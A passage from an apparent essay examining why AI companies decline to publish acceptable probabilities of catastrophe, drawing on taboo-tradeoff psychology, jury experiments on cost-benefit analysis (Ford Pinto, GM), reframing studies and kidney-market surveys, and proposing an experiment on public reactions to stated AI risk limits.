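Let *p* be 90% and *w* be 80%. The game then lasts five rounds on average, so cooperating is worth 1 / 0.2 = 5 to the helper. Defecting is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8, so the helper does better by cooperating without looking.

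If the partner allowed looking, the helper would defect whenever the envelope contained 20, because cooperation is worth only 5. The partner could then expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1 per round and would be better off not playing, so the partner has good reason to leave as soon as the helper looks, even if the helper goes on to cooperate. If *w* were 96%, cooperation would be worth 25, so even the highest reward would not tempt the helper, and looking would be harmless. If *w* were 70%, cooperation would be worth only 3.3, and trust would collapse.

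Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, show that cooperating without looking can be an equilibrium in a single round if the partner can leave before the helper acts. If cooperating once is worth 5 to the helper and the other payoffs stay the same, this is the equilibrium when *p* is between about 83% and 95%. Below that range, the partner leaves because the helper would defect without looking. Above it, high rewards are so rare that the partner tolerates a helper who looks.

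The taboo can arise without anyone doing these sums. In simulations by both teams, players who copied successful strategies also learned not to look. In the same way, people could come to feel that looking is wrong. Hoffman and colleagues predict that taboos on tradeoffs will appear where temptations are large but rare and giving in does great harm, but note that nobody has yet shown this.

AI development may fit that description. A company's commercial interests often favour safety, but in a close race, skipping a safeguard could occasionally be very profitable. The public, as the partner, might then distrust a company that had calculated how much it would gain by skipping one.

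The comparison is imperfect because the game works only if the partner can see whether the helper looks, whereas a company can do its calculations in private. When a company names no number, outsiders cannot tell whether it has never considered the tradeoff or has already calculated it.

The other problem is deciding which considerations count as looking. Hoffman and colleagues say that people want politicians to consider deaths before invading a country, but not their own chances of re-election. By the same reasoning, a company that estimates how many people its AI might kill is doing what the public wants. Under their model, people have a reason to distrust a company that calculates what it would gain by accepting more deaths. But a company could publish a limit on the chance of mass death, with no mention of revenue, without losing trust.

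### Explanations that need no taboo

**Uncertainty.** *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that a risk threshold should be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to agree on whether a model has crossed it. It also says that risk models covering every scenario are extremely difficult to build. A company can define a catastrophe as 100 deaths without a forecast, but it needs a forecast to check whether the chance of such a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000.

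The immaturity of the science explains why companies don't publish risk estimates better than it explains why they don't publish limits. A company can decide on a limit before it can measure the risk well, just as a town can set a speed limit before it owns a speed camera. Stelling and colleagues accept that the science is immature, but they reply that a company will operate with some risk tolerance anyway and could state the one it currently uses.

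**Lawsuits.** In 2014 General Motors (GM) recalled cars with faulty ignition switches. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, found no evidence that GM had ever fully compared the costs and benefits of a repair. He suggests that the company had learned to avoid such analyses because juries had imposed huge punitive damages on carmakers that had conducted them.

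The best-known example is the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could catch fire. According to the Cato Institute's *Pricing Lives*, a review of a book by Viscusi, Ford valued each burn death at $200,000, and jurors learned that a fix would have cost $11 a car. *Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000) reports an experiment with almost 500 people eligible for jury service, in which such analyses made punitive awards more frequent. Viscusi's account of GM's motives is still an inference, since the company never gave the reason he attributes to it.

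An AI company's lawyers might worry that a court could read a sentence accepting a 1% chance of a catastrophe as proof that the company foresaw the deaths. A definition of severe harm would not be evidence of that. If fear of lawsuits is the main obstacle, more companies should state numbers once they have legal protection, such as the "safe harbor" Viscusi proposes for companies that make responsible risk decisions.

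**Competition.** A company that publishes a strict limit may have to stop while its rivals continue. A definition of severity doesn't create this risk, because it never stops a release by itself. If competition is why companies won't name a number, they should be more willing to accept a limit that binds all of them. Anthropic's promises to delay, which depend on what its competitors do, are consistent with this. But competition doesn't explain why no company has published a limit high enough that it would rarely have to stop. Fear of outrage does, because a high limit is the most likely to appal people.

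**Blame.** Fiske and Tetlock describe how officials escape anger over unavoidable tradeoffs by concealing the decision, obscuring it with appeals to shared values, postponing it or passing it to someone else. Opposition politicians have an incentive to expose the tradeoff because they don't have to make it. Governments have mostly let AI companies choose their own limits, which fits this pattern.

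Fear of blame may lead officials to avoid a decision even when no money is involved. Fiske and Tetlock cite a simulation in which people playing drug regulators had to decide whether to approve a drug that would kill some patients and save more. When they had to answer for the decision in public, many tried to delay it or hand it to another agency. If blame is the main obstacle to stating an acceptable level of AI risk, companies and governments should avoid naming one even when the benefit of AI is cures for disease. They should find it easier to name one in that case if the obstacle is a taboo on trading lives for money.

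One explanation is that vague wording gives a company the flexibility to decide later. A precise limit can become embarrassing, as xAI's draft thresholds did, or lead to a fine in California if the company breaks it. A figure for the severity of a harm leaves the company free as long as it doesn't also state a probability. If this explanation is right, we would expect companies to be vague wherever a precise statement would bind them, including on matters that have nothing to do with death.

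### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Each explanation can account for companies stating severity but not probability, so that pattern alone cannot tell us which is right. The explanations differ more in what should end the silence:

| Explanation | What should make companies or governments more willing to state a probability |
|---|---|
| Taboo | Benefits in lives instead of money |
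| Distrust of those who look | A limit that makes no reference to the company's gains |
| Uncertainty | More reliable estimates |
| Lawsuits | Legal protection for risk analyses |
| Competition | A limit that applies to every rival |
| Blame | Another body that takes responsibility for the figure |
| Flexibility | Little except a legal requirement |

Some evidence suggests that a taboo on pricing lives isn't the whole explanation. OpenAI and xAI include economic damage in their definitions of serious harm. Companies routinely risk financial damage for financial gain, so the taboo shouldn't prevent either company from stating an acceptable chance of a purely economic disaster, but neither has stated one. Uncertainty, competition and the desire for flexibility would each explain why they haven't given a number for economic damage as well as for deaths.

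The definitions also put deaths and dollars side by side. If the two harms in each definition are meant to be equally bad, xAI's figures of 100 deaths or $1 billion imply $10 million per death, and the figures in California's law, 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion, imply $20 million per victim. A strong taboo on any comparison of deaths with money should have discouraged such wording. The wording is consistent with a weaker taboo on saying that one would accept deaths in return for money, because both definitions describe outcomes to avoid.

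Aviation regulators publish an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure, and they have long records of accidents to work from. This seems to be evidence that AI companies don't name a number because they are too uncertain about the risk. But aviation's limits also apply to every manufacturer, and a public body takes responsibility for them, so AI companies' concerns about competition and blame could also explain the difference. An AI company that had a reliable estimate of some risk and still refused to set a limit for it would be a more informative case, because uncertainty about the risk would not explain its refusal.

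Companies' private documents would be even more revealing. If executives feel tainted by the calculation, they should avoid it even in private. If they fear only the public's reaction, they should calculate and keep the result to themselves. If they fear lawsuits, they should avoid written figures, since a court might obtain them. Anthropic has acknowledged that it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damages, which suggests that a sense of taint does not stop everyone there. If companies gave probabilities to the EU's AI Office in confidence but withheld them from the public, that would also suggest that taint does not stop them from calculating.

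The refusal probably has several causes. Uncertainty is the simplest explanation for the lack of published estimates. Companies may avoid setting strict limits because they face competition and want to stay flexible. A taboo may matter most in explaining the lack of lenient limits, which would lose a company little business but could make it look monstrous.

### Whether refusal can be reasonable

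Refusing to name a price can protect a rule. Once an official names one, the next argument is about raising or lowering it. Fiske and Tetlock mention that a complete ban on buying and selling certain things may also stop the rich from exploiting poor people who are desperate enough to sell. Similarly, a company that won't discuss how many deaths are acceptable gives its sales team no figure to bargain over. In the envelope game, both players gain when the helper doesn't calculate.

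Hoffman and colleagues nevertheless argue that policies against taboo tradeoffs, such as bans on euthanasia, are "socially suboptimal". People who advocate these policies gain a reputation for being principled, while everyone bears the harms.

Economists add that refusing to state the tradeoff doesn't avoid it. Viscusi argues that governments have to value the risk of death because resources are limited and there are many ways to spend them on health and safety.

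Viscusi gives an example in which a regulator's refusal to value lives led it to assign them a lower value. In 1982 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, proposed a rule on informing workers about hazardous chemicals. OSHA considered lives too sacred to value, so it counted only the lost earnings and medical costs that the rule would prevent. By that measure the rule's costs exceeded its benefits, and the White House budget office rejected it. The government asked Viscusi to settle the dispute. He used a value of $3 million per statistical life, about ten times OSHA's figure. The benefits then exceeded the costs, and the Reagan administration approved the rule.

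Scarcity forces people to choose, but their choices don't prove that they have a consistent price in mind. Fiske and Tetlock call that inference a fallacy, because people keep different parts of life separate and rarely compare them on one scale. An AI company may likewise accept a risk without having decided what a life is worth.

Whether a refusal is reasonable depends on what the person or company does next. Someone who refuses a billionaire's offer of money to end a friendship keeps the friend. A company that declines to discuss acceptable risk and then releases the model has still accepted some risk in exchange for the benefits of release, without disclosing how much. To make its refusal binding, it would have to give up the freedom to proceed, for example by letting an outside body block any release above a fixed level of risk. That body would need to estimate the probability and severity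 of harm, but it would not need to put a price on a life.

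## Experiments on how people judge those who weigh lives against money

If a taboo helps keep AI companies quiet about acceptable risk, we would expect people to think worse of anyone who openly weighs lives against money, even someone who then chooses to save the lives. Researchers have tested this by describing a decision to people and asking them to judge whoever made it. Most of these experiments involve hospitals, carmakers or epidemics, so applying their results to AI requires some inference.

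### Markets in votes and organs

Tetlock and colleagues ran their first experiment between 1991 and 1994 with 127 students from political groups on campus. They could place 90 of the students in one of four camps: 34 liberals, 30 conservatives, 14 Marxist socialists and 12 libertarians.

The students judged five routine tradeoffs, such as paying for food, a house or a lawyer. They also judged nine taboo ones, including selling organs, votes or the right to adopt an orphan, and paying someone else to serve one's jail sentence. They rated how much each deal angered them, whether the law should allow it, and whether a person who would permit it was cruel or crazy. The researchers combined these ratings into a moral outrage score from 1 to 7.

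The taboo tradeoffs averaged 4.48 and the routine ones 2.68. Nearly all the gap came from the liberals, conservatives and socialists. The taboo tradeoffs barely bothered the libertarians, whose written comments showed more anger at people who wanted to ban such deals. Socialists took more offence than the others at routine tradeoffs, and liberals objected more than conservatives did to paying doctors and lawyers. Twelve libertarians are too few for a precise estimate, but the contrast is large. It suggests that a company's engineers, investors and critics could react very differently to the same published risk limit.

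The researchers also asked how willing the students were to campaign against an invented proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Half answered before they read about the tradeoffs and half afterwards. Willingness was higher among those who answered afterwards for both liberals (5.68, compared with 4.35 before) and conservatives (5.46, compared with 4.48). It was about 2.1 for libertarians and about 5.4 for socialists, whether they answered before or after.

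None of the students had made or approved a taboo tradeoff, so the rise among liberals and conservatives fits the mere contemplation effect. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the list may instead have made supporters of such markets seem more powerful and a campaign against them more urgent. In that case the students were responding to a threat, whether or not they felt tainted.

### A hospital director's decision

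None of those nine deals involved weighing money against a death. For the next experiment, Tetlock and colleagues wrote a story about a hospital director, Robert, who can save Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a liver transplant. In the taboo version, the transplant costs $1 million, which Robert could instead spend on better equipment and on salaries to attract talented doctors. In the tragic version, there is only one liver, and an equally sick six-year-old also needs it.

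Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and made it only after much thought. With two possible outcomes for each tradeoff, this gave eight versions of the story, and each of the 228 participants read one. Their average outrage, again from 1 to 7, was as follows:

| Robert's choice | Quick and easy | Slow and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
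| Taboo: spends the money on the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Tragic: saves Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Tragic: saves the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

Participants judged Robert most favorably when he saved Johnny without hesitating. Their outrage was more than twice as high when he saved Johnny after long thought, although the boy lived either way. Their willingness to see Robert fired or punished, or to end a friendship with him, also rose from 1.66 to about 3.1. In the tragic version, however, they judged him more favorably when he thought for a long time.

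Still, 3.43 is below the middle of the scale. Hesitating before saving Johnny worsened Robert's rating by about 1.9 points, while quickly choosing the money worsened it by about 3.6. If people judge companies in the same way, a company that calculates and then holds back a dangerous model would attract some suspicion, but much less than one that releases the model for profit.

The story varied both how long Robert took and how hard he found the choice. Someone who agonises over $1 million was presumably tempted by it, so participants could have taken his hesitation as a sign of what he might do next time. They would then be acting like the partner in the envelope game, who distrusts a helper for looking at the reward. Another version could separate delay from temptation by having Robert take a long time because he is checking whether the operation would work.

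Participants also rated how willing they were to volunteer for a campaign to increase organ donation. After a taboo story, the average rating was 5.33 if Robert had decided slowly and 4.46 if he had decided quickly. Both versions described the same need for organs, so a greater sense of need probably doesn't explain the difference. It is easier to explain if reading about someone weighing a boy's life against money made people want to reaffirm the value of life.

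Robert's choice differs from an AI company's because Johnny is a specific person who will die without the operation. A company that releases a model accepts a small chance of killing people whom nobody can identify in advance. Carmakers make a similar decision when they turn down a safety improvement, and American juries have often judged them for it.

### What the Pinto memo was

American juries can add punitive damages to the compensation a company owes, to punish it and deter others. In 1972 a car struck a Ford Pinto from behind on a California freeway, and the Pinto caught fire. Its driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her passenger, thirteen-year-old Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. In 1978 a jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford, which the judge cut to $3.5 million.

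The Pinto case is famous for the "Pinto memo", in which Ford weighed safety changes costing $137.5 million against benefits of $49.6 million. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz found that the popular story, in which Ford used the memo to decide that paying for deaths was cheaper than fixing the Pinto, was mostly wrong. As WardsAuto recounts, the memo covered American vehicles in general, dealt with rollovers rather than rear-end crashes, and left out the cost of lawsuits. Ford wrote it for federal regulators, who put a value on life themselves. It dates from 1973, about three years after the Pinto went into production, so it could not have guided the original design.

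Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, accepts that the memo was about rollovers but objects to the value it put on each death. He says Ford took the figure from typical court awards, which mainly replace a victim's lost income and leave out most of what people would pay to avoid being killed. He also says lawyers used the memo in court to portray Ford as callous, though it dealt with a different kind of accident.

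Based on the trial record, Schwartz still thought it plausible that Ford had turned down about $9 worth of improvements per car because of their cost, knowing that more customers might die. The appeals court pointed to another document, in which Ford engineers recommended delaying safer fuel tanks until 1976 to save $20.9 million.

The Pinto's safety record is mixed as well. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) cites Schwartz's figure of 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million Pintos per year, slightly below the 7.3 for small cars in general. But in rear-end crashes with fire, the Pinto's death rate was about 22% higher than comparable cars'. The jury therefore had grounds to punish Ford for the design, regardless of its views on putting a price on life.

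General Motors provides a clearer example of a company pricing deaths in its own cars. In 1973 Edward Ivey, an engineer, valued each death at $200,000 and concluded that preventing all fires fed by leaking fuel would be worth only $2.20 per new car. But he also wrote that "a human fatality is really beyond value, subjectively". In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages, later reduced to around $1 billion, to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. Their lawyers argued that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car.

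One juror in that case complained, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." In an earlier trial over GM's pickup trucks, jurors kept telling an interviewer that "they knew". The first juror objected to treating people as statistics, while the others objected to selling a vehicle that the company knew was dangerous. Jurors may also have thought $200,000 was too low. By 1999, economists' estimates were about 35 times higher, which would easily have justified the cost of moving the tank. We can't tell from the verdict alone which of these objections mattered most.

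### Mock jurors and the cost of analysis

Viscusi tried to separate some of these objections in a 2000 experiment. He gave invented cases to 489 people eligible for jury service. In the main versions, a carmaker could have prevented ten expected deaths with a safer electrical system costing $40 million, or $400 per vehicle, but decided against it. Courts then awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company changed its later designs. Participants read standard legal instructions and decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much. A follow-up study with 206 people tested two more versions.

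| What the company did before rejecting the safer design | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, the regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Follow-up: an engineer's analysis that the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
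| Follow-up: an analysis whose purpose the company explained | 76% | $1 million |

The safer design cost $4 million for each life it would save. The regulator's standard of $3 million per life entitled the company to reject that design, but the company that used this standard faced the largest award.

A taboo could explain why people punish a company for pricing lives at all, but not why they would punish a higher price more severely. Viscusi suggests that jurors treated the company's figure as an anchor, a starting point they had to exceed to send a message. The two median awards are consistent with this, at about 4.4 and 3.3 times the company's value of a life. By the same mechanism, an AI company that published a generous value of life might face a larger penalty after an accident.

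Viscusi's accounts of the study differ on whether analysis also made punitive damages more likely. He reports in his working-paper abstract that it did, but writes in his 2015 article that their frequency did not change when the company used the $800,000 figure. The finding that analysis led to larger awards is therefore more reliable.

Most participants wanted to punish the company even when it had done no analysis. Skipping the analysis reduced the typical award but did little to prevent one.

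However, the companies in this comparison also differed in what they knew. The company that did no analysis thought there might be some risk but didn't believe it would be significant, while the companies that did an analysis knew they were failing to prevent ten expected deaths. Participants may have punished them for knowing this rather than for pricing a life. A researcher could test this by describing a company that estimates the deaths, never gives them a monetary value, and rejects the safer design anyway.

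In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun accepts the finding but questions Viscusi's explanation. Viscusi attributed the result to hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was. But all the participants knew about the deaths, and Viscusi had no evidence that those who read about an analysis thought the accident had been more likely. MacCoun suggests that people's ideas of justice and blame may conflict with the principles of risk analysis. If so, better education about probability wouldn't necessarily make them more lenient.

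MacCoun also warns that simulations can reveal a bias but are a poor guide to its size in real trials. Viscusi's participants decided alone, without hearing the arguments of a full trial or discussing the case with other jurors.

The last row of the table is more encouraging for companies that want to be open. In that version, the company explained that similar analyses had led to stronger doors and better stability controls, and that it had chosen other changes that might save more lives for less money. The typical award fell to the level faced by a company that had done no analysis. With only about a hundred people in each version of the follow-up, the fall in support for punitive damages from 85% to 76% could be chance, but the gap between 76% and 89% within the follow-up is less likely to be. Besides defending cost-benefit analysis, though, the explanation gave the company a good safety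 record and put lives on both sides of the choice.

Telling people how to do the calculation seems to help less. Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, found that mock jurors would not or could not follow model instructions for setting economically efficient awards. Judges may be easier to persuade. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that a sample of state judges made fewer mistakes about risk than jurors did and were less inclined to demand zero risk. MacCoun doubts that judges are much better, at least on hindsight bias, because other studies have found it in professional judges too. An AI company therefore can't assume that a limit that satisfies a regulator would also satisfy a court.

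### Whom people trust before anything goes wrong

The public has to decide whether to trust an AI company before anyone has died, so experiments on trust are more directly relevant to that decision than experiments on jurors, who judge a company after a death.

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested the reasoning behind the envelope game with real money. Participants could pay to help someone else. In one experiment they could check the exact cost before deciding, and in another the researchers timed their decisions. A different participant then decided how much money to entrust to the helper, who could return some of it or keep it all.

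People were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they decided. Observers trusted these uncalculating helpers more than those who calculated before helping, and the trust was justified, because the uncalculating helpers later returned more money. Distrusting people who calculate can therefore be a reasonable judgment of their character.

But these helpers chose not to look at the cost to themselves, so the result doesn't show how people would judge a company that estimates deaths instead of profits.

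*Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (Everett, Colombatto and colleagues, 2021) examined how people judged leaders who openly weighed lives during the Covid-19 pandemic. The study's 23,929 participants, from 22 countries, read about leaders who took different positions on dilemmas such as whether to give scarce ventilators to younger patients first. Other dilemmas concerned impartiality, such as whether a country should keep medicine for its own citizens or send it wherever in the world it would do the most good.

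Participants had less trust in leaders who were willing to sacrifice some people to save a larger number, and more trust in leaders who wanted to help everyone equally, wherever they lived. The same pattern appeared in participants' ratings of the leaders and in their choices about whom to trust with money.

Both positions rest on counting lives, so people can't have objected to counting alone. They objected when a leader used the count to justify harming particular people. An AI company that accepted a chance of mass death in return for new medicines could face the same objection, since many of those at risk would never have agreed to the exchange. But a company doesn't choose who would die, and the deaths would be an unwanted side effect of its plan. The experiment doesn't show which of these features would matter more. Its dilemmas also mostly involved trading lives for other lives, so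 it provides little evidence about how people judge leaders who weigh lives against money.

### Where sacred values bend

People who condemn a tradeoff in an experiment may still accept one when the numbers change. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, studied people who said they would not give up some value no matter how large the benefit. Many accepted a tradeoff when the probability or amount of harm was small compared with the benefit. Asking them to think of counterexamples also weakened their claims. Baron and Leshner concluded that people often state such absolute rules without thinking through the exceptions.

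This finding suggests that people should be more flexible about AI risk limits when the probabilities are tiny, but less flexible when the possible harm is enormous, and a limit could involve both. People might accept a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that kills a thousand people and still refuse any stated chance of human extinction. A company might therefore find it easier to start by publishing limits for the less severe harms in its safety framework.

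In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments...*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) found similar flexibility in a dilemma about war. Bombing civilians would make the enemy surrender sooner, saving a larger number of soldiers. Participants could choose how many civilians to sacrifice, whereas the usual trolley problem only lets them sacrifice someone or not. Many chose to sacrifice some civilians to save some of the soldiers. Their answers changed with the number of civilian deaths needed to save each soldier, and were largely consistent with one another, as economists would expect of a rational chooser.

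The study shows that people can make graded judgements about mass death, which is what setting a risk tolerance requires. However, the dilemma was a tragic tradeoff, with lives on both sides, so the study doesn't contradict Tetlock and colleagues' results about weighing lives against money. Participants also said what they themselves thought was right, rather than judging someone else for naming an acceptable number of deaths. A voter could privately accept a small risk from AI for its benefits and still be appalled by an executive who announced that the same level of risk was acceptable.

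### How to test a stated limit on AI risk

No published experiment appears to have tested how people judge an AI company or official who states an acceptable chance of catastrophe. Such an experiment would be cheap and could avoid some of the problems in the earlier ones.

Suppose that participants read about a company that is about to release a new model. In every version, independent assessors estimate a 1 in 10 million chance per year that the model will cause an accident killing more than 1,000 people, and the company goes ahead. Because the danger, the company's knowledge of it and the decision never change, participants can't be reacting to differences in those. Only the public statement varies:

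- **No number.** The company promises that safety comes first.
- **Strict limit.** It will accept a chance of at most 1 in a million per year.
- **Lenient limit.** It will accept a chance of at most 1 in 1,000 per year.
- **Limit based on revenue.** It will accept at most 1 in a million, a figure it chose by weighing expected deaths against income.
- **Regulator's limit.** A public body has set the maximum at 1 in a million, and the company will comply.

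If people object to any stated number, they should judge the company with the strict limit more harshly than the one that gives no number. If they object only to calculating the gains from taking risks, they should judge the company that mentions revenue most harshly, and the strict limit should not count against a company. If they judge a company less harshly when a regulator sets the limit, that would suggest companies could avoid much of the blame by letting someone else choose the figure. The lenient limit would test whether people condemn a company for stating a high tolerance even when its actual risk is far lower.

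Participants could answer Tetlock and colleagues' questions about anger, punishment and character. Half should judge the company before any accident and half after reading that one has happened, because a statement that builds trust beforehand might count against the company in court. The researchers should also record participants' politics, because the libertarians reacted so differently.

The experiment would need many more people than the one about Robert, which had about 28 per version. If individual scores typically vary by about 1.5 points around the average, an experiment with groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of 1.1 points or more. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.4 points, about a fifth of what Robert lost by hesitating before he saved Johnny, would take roughly 220 people per version.

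Another version would be closer to the carmakers' cases. The company would publish no limit, and a journalist would obtain an internal memo showing that executives had accepted a chance of 1 in a million. If the leak angered people much more than publishing the same limit did, a company that already makes such calculations would have a reason to disclose them before they leak.

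## Experiments on describing the tradeoff differently

A company that wants to release a risky AI model for profit can reframe this taboo tradeoff in three ways. It can present the tradeoff as tragic by pointing to the cures the model might bring, or as routine by calling the release an ordinary product decision. It can also argue that every option does some harm, so people should choose the one that does the most good in return. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of AI development to risky surgery on a dying patient is an example of the third.

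A new description of a choice can reveal something true about it, such as that some cures depend on the release, or it can hide what would be lost. Participants in experiments can rarely check which it does, but some results suggest how carefully they think about it.

### Profits described as cures

*Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) says people "often acquiesce" when someone redescribes a taboo tradeoff as routine or tragic. *From the Commercial to the Communal* (McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock, 2012) later measured the size of the effect in studies of churches and drug companies.

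In one study, 242 adults read about either a drug company or a software company that had lost $50 million developing a new product and might raise the price of a popular one to make up for it. Some read that the company needed the money to continue research that would "benefit everyone", and others read that it wanted to continue its record profits for investors. Participants then rated how fair the price rise was and how much they supported it, and the researchers turned these ratings into a distress score from 1 to 7. Two further studies, with 237 students and 158 adults, used similar stories.

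| Price rise | Distress when the reason was profit | Distress when the reason was research |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5.56 | 4.61 |
| Software | 4.53 | 4.53 |
| Cholesterol drug | 4.53 | 3.47 |
| Anti-wrinkle drug | About 3.0 | About 3.0 |
| Medicine, after a neutral writing task | 5.86 | 4.97 |
| Medicine, after writing about how to persuade a friend | 5.21 | 5.29 |

Mentioning research lowered distress by about one point, but only for medicines that people need. "Acquiesce" is too strong for some of these results. A score of 4.61 is above the middle of the scale, so the average participant disliked the price rise even when it paid for research.

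The last two rows are the most relevant to AI companies, because a company that talks about cures will often be addressing people who already suspect its motives. Before reading about the drug company, some participants planned how to talk a busy friend into helping them with a weekend's work, which got them thinking about persuasion. For them, the research justification no longer had any advantage. McGraw and colleagues suggest that suspicious people give a company some credit for being honest about wanting profits. The groups had only about 40 people each, so the size of the change is uncertain.

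McGraw and colleagues told students that the Catholic Church in the United States was sending requests for Masses to priests in India because it had too few priests of its own. Some students read that all priests are equal in God's eyes, and others read that the Church was matching supply with demand. The religious explanation lowered distress more when students were distracted, by 1.5 points among those who had a hard number to remember and 0.6 points among those who had an easy one.

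The kinder description worked best when people were distracted and stopped working when they were alert to persuasion. This suggests that it didn't work by giving people a fact they needed, since such a fact should help at least as much when they think carefully. McGraw and colleagues themselves write of "disguising" taboo tradeoffs. However, both justifications for the drug price could be true, since the same revenue can pay for research and reward investors. A company could make the research justification easier to believe by committing the extra money to research in a way outsiders can check.

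Describing a taboo tradeoff as routine seems less promising. In an earlier version of the Mass study, with 101 students, the supply-and-demand explanation left distress at 3.78, about the same as no explanation (4.00), while the religious one lowered it to 2.81. People seem to accept market language where they already expect a market. McGraw, Tetlock and Kristel found in *The Limits of Fungibility* (2003) that people treated an offer to buy one of their possessions as routine if they had acquired it in a market relationship. Offers for possessions acquired through a communal relationship distressed them, and they named erratically high prices. Calling an AI release a normal business decision might therefore reassure people who see AI as a product, but not those who see it as a danger to everyone.

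### Admitting that there is a tradeoff

In *Coping With Trade-Offs* (2000), Tetlock describes research in which he changed the proposal itself as well as the way people talked about it. As the economist Bryan Caplan recounts in *Tetlock and Taboo*, 90% of respondents opposed markets in organs and in babies for adoption. Many objected that the rich would get the organs and babies, that desperate poor people would sell, or that other solutions might exist. Tetlock then asked them to imagine that the poor had vouchers, that everyone had a generous guaranteed income, and that every other method had failed. Opposition fell to 60%, so about a third of the opponents had objections that a better policy could meet.

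Tetlock also studied how students who were pro-choice, pro-life or ambivalent about abortion judged politicians. Some politicians denied that abortion involved any tradeoff, some admitted one, and some explained at length why both sides had a point. The more complex a politician's explanation, the less students on the politician's own side trusted and respected them. Politicians who gave complex explanations gained little or nothing from the other side, and only deeply ambivalent students preferred them.

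This seems to conflict with the hospital study in the previous section, where participants thought better of a director who agonised over which of two boys to save. Abortion also involves a conflict between sacred values, but most of the students had already taken a side. An AI executive who says that both caution and speed could save lives might therefore win over undecided people but lose the trust of committed supporters. If AI becomes a more partisan issue, fewer people will be undecided.

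### When every option does some harm

*Moral choice when harming is unavoidable* (Berman and Kupor, 2020) reports six studies with 2,152 participants in total. In the first study, people chose between two plans for growing food. One group could feed 100 families without clearing any rainforest, or 500 by clearing one acre. The other group could feed 100 families by clearing one acre, or 500 by clearing two. In both groups, clearing one more acre would feed 400 more families, but 46% of the first group chose to clear it, compared with 78% of the second.

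The difference was larger when lives were at stake. Participants playing a doctor could take a dying child off life support to save $60,000 for cancer research, and 29% did so. Others had to choose between taking one child off life support to save $800 and taking two off to save $50,000. Of these, 70% chose two, although the second child's death saved less money than the single death in the first version.

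Berman and Kupor explain this by saying that people mainly want to avoid causing any harm. Once they can't, they want the harm to have been worth it, much as people spend more money to justify what they have already spent. In another study, participants who could avoid damaging the ozone layer said they mostly wanted to do as little harm as possible. Those who had to damage it gave more weight to getting enough benefit in return.

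The shift also occurred among people who held the value sacred. Of 396 participants, 76% said that cutting down tropical rainforest was unacceptable however great the benefits. Still, 42% of them chose to clear an acre to get four extra water-treatment plants when they could have left the forest alone, and 67% chose to clear the extra acre when both plans required some clearing. Among the remaining participants, the figures were 68% and 74%, a difference that could be due to chance.

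A version of the trolley problem suggests that "The danger is coming anyway, so we may as well get the benefits" is a weaker argument for a company to make than these results make it seem. In this version, a runaway trolley will kill 11 people. When participants could push one person onto the track to save three, only 26% did. Others had to push either one person to save three or two people to save five, and 39% pushed two. When pushing one would save only two people and pushing two would still save five, 59% pushed two.

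Somebody was going to die in every version, but participants became more willing to do harm only when they could not avoid pushing somebody themselves. By the same logic, a company can't make a risky release more acceptable just by pointing out that a rival may cause a catastrophe or that patients will die waiting for cures. A company that holds back has not caused those deaths in the way that someone who pushes a person has. The argument might work better for a company that already runs a dangerous model and can't withdraw it, because that company would be choosing how much harm to do.

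Participants also faced different options, not different descriptions of the same options. The second acre of rainforest added to a loss that had become unavoidable. To use these findings honestly, a company would have to show that it has no harmless option. If it could delay the release with little downside, denying this would hide the option many people would prefer.

### More transplants, and who pays for them

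Kidney transplants are a case where a taboo market could save lives. About 95,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney in 2018, and US law forbids paying donors. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019), in *Paying for Kidneys?*, told 2,666 Americans about the shortage and asked whether they would support a system that paid donors. The experiment varied how many transplants the new system would provide, from 19,000 a year, roughly the existing number, to 38,000, enough to meet the annual need. Every participant read about the shortage, so the experiment can't show how learning about it affects support.

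Support averaged 57% with no extra transplants and about 70% when the system met the full need. Individual responses varied much more than these averages suggest:

| Response to paying donors | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| In favour at every number of transplants | 46% |
| Opposed at every number | 21% |
| Opposed at first, then in favour as the number rose | 18% |
| In favour at first, then opposed as the number rose | 4.5% |
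| Other patterns | About 11% |

Roughly two in five people who opposed payment when it brought no extra transplants changed their minds when the gain was large enough. Similarly, some people in Baron and Leshner's study gave up supposedly absolute rules when the numbers changed.

Who paid the donor mattered slightly more than doubling the number of transplants. Support was about 15 percentage points lower if the patient paid than if a public agency did, while doubling transplants raised it by about 13 points. Participants worried that rich patients would get the kidneys. Support changed little with the size of the payment ($30,000 or $100,000) or whether it was in cash. *Efficiency-Morality Trade-Offs in Repugnant Transactions*, a related experiment by the same economists, found that the median respondent would accept public payments if they raised the annual kidney supply by six percentage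 points, and private payments if they raised it by thirty.

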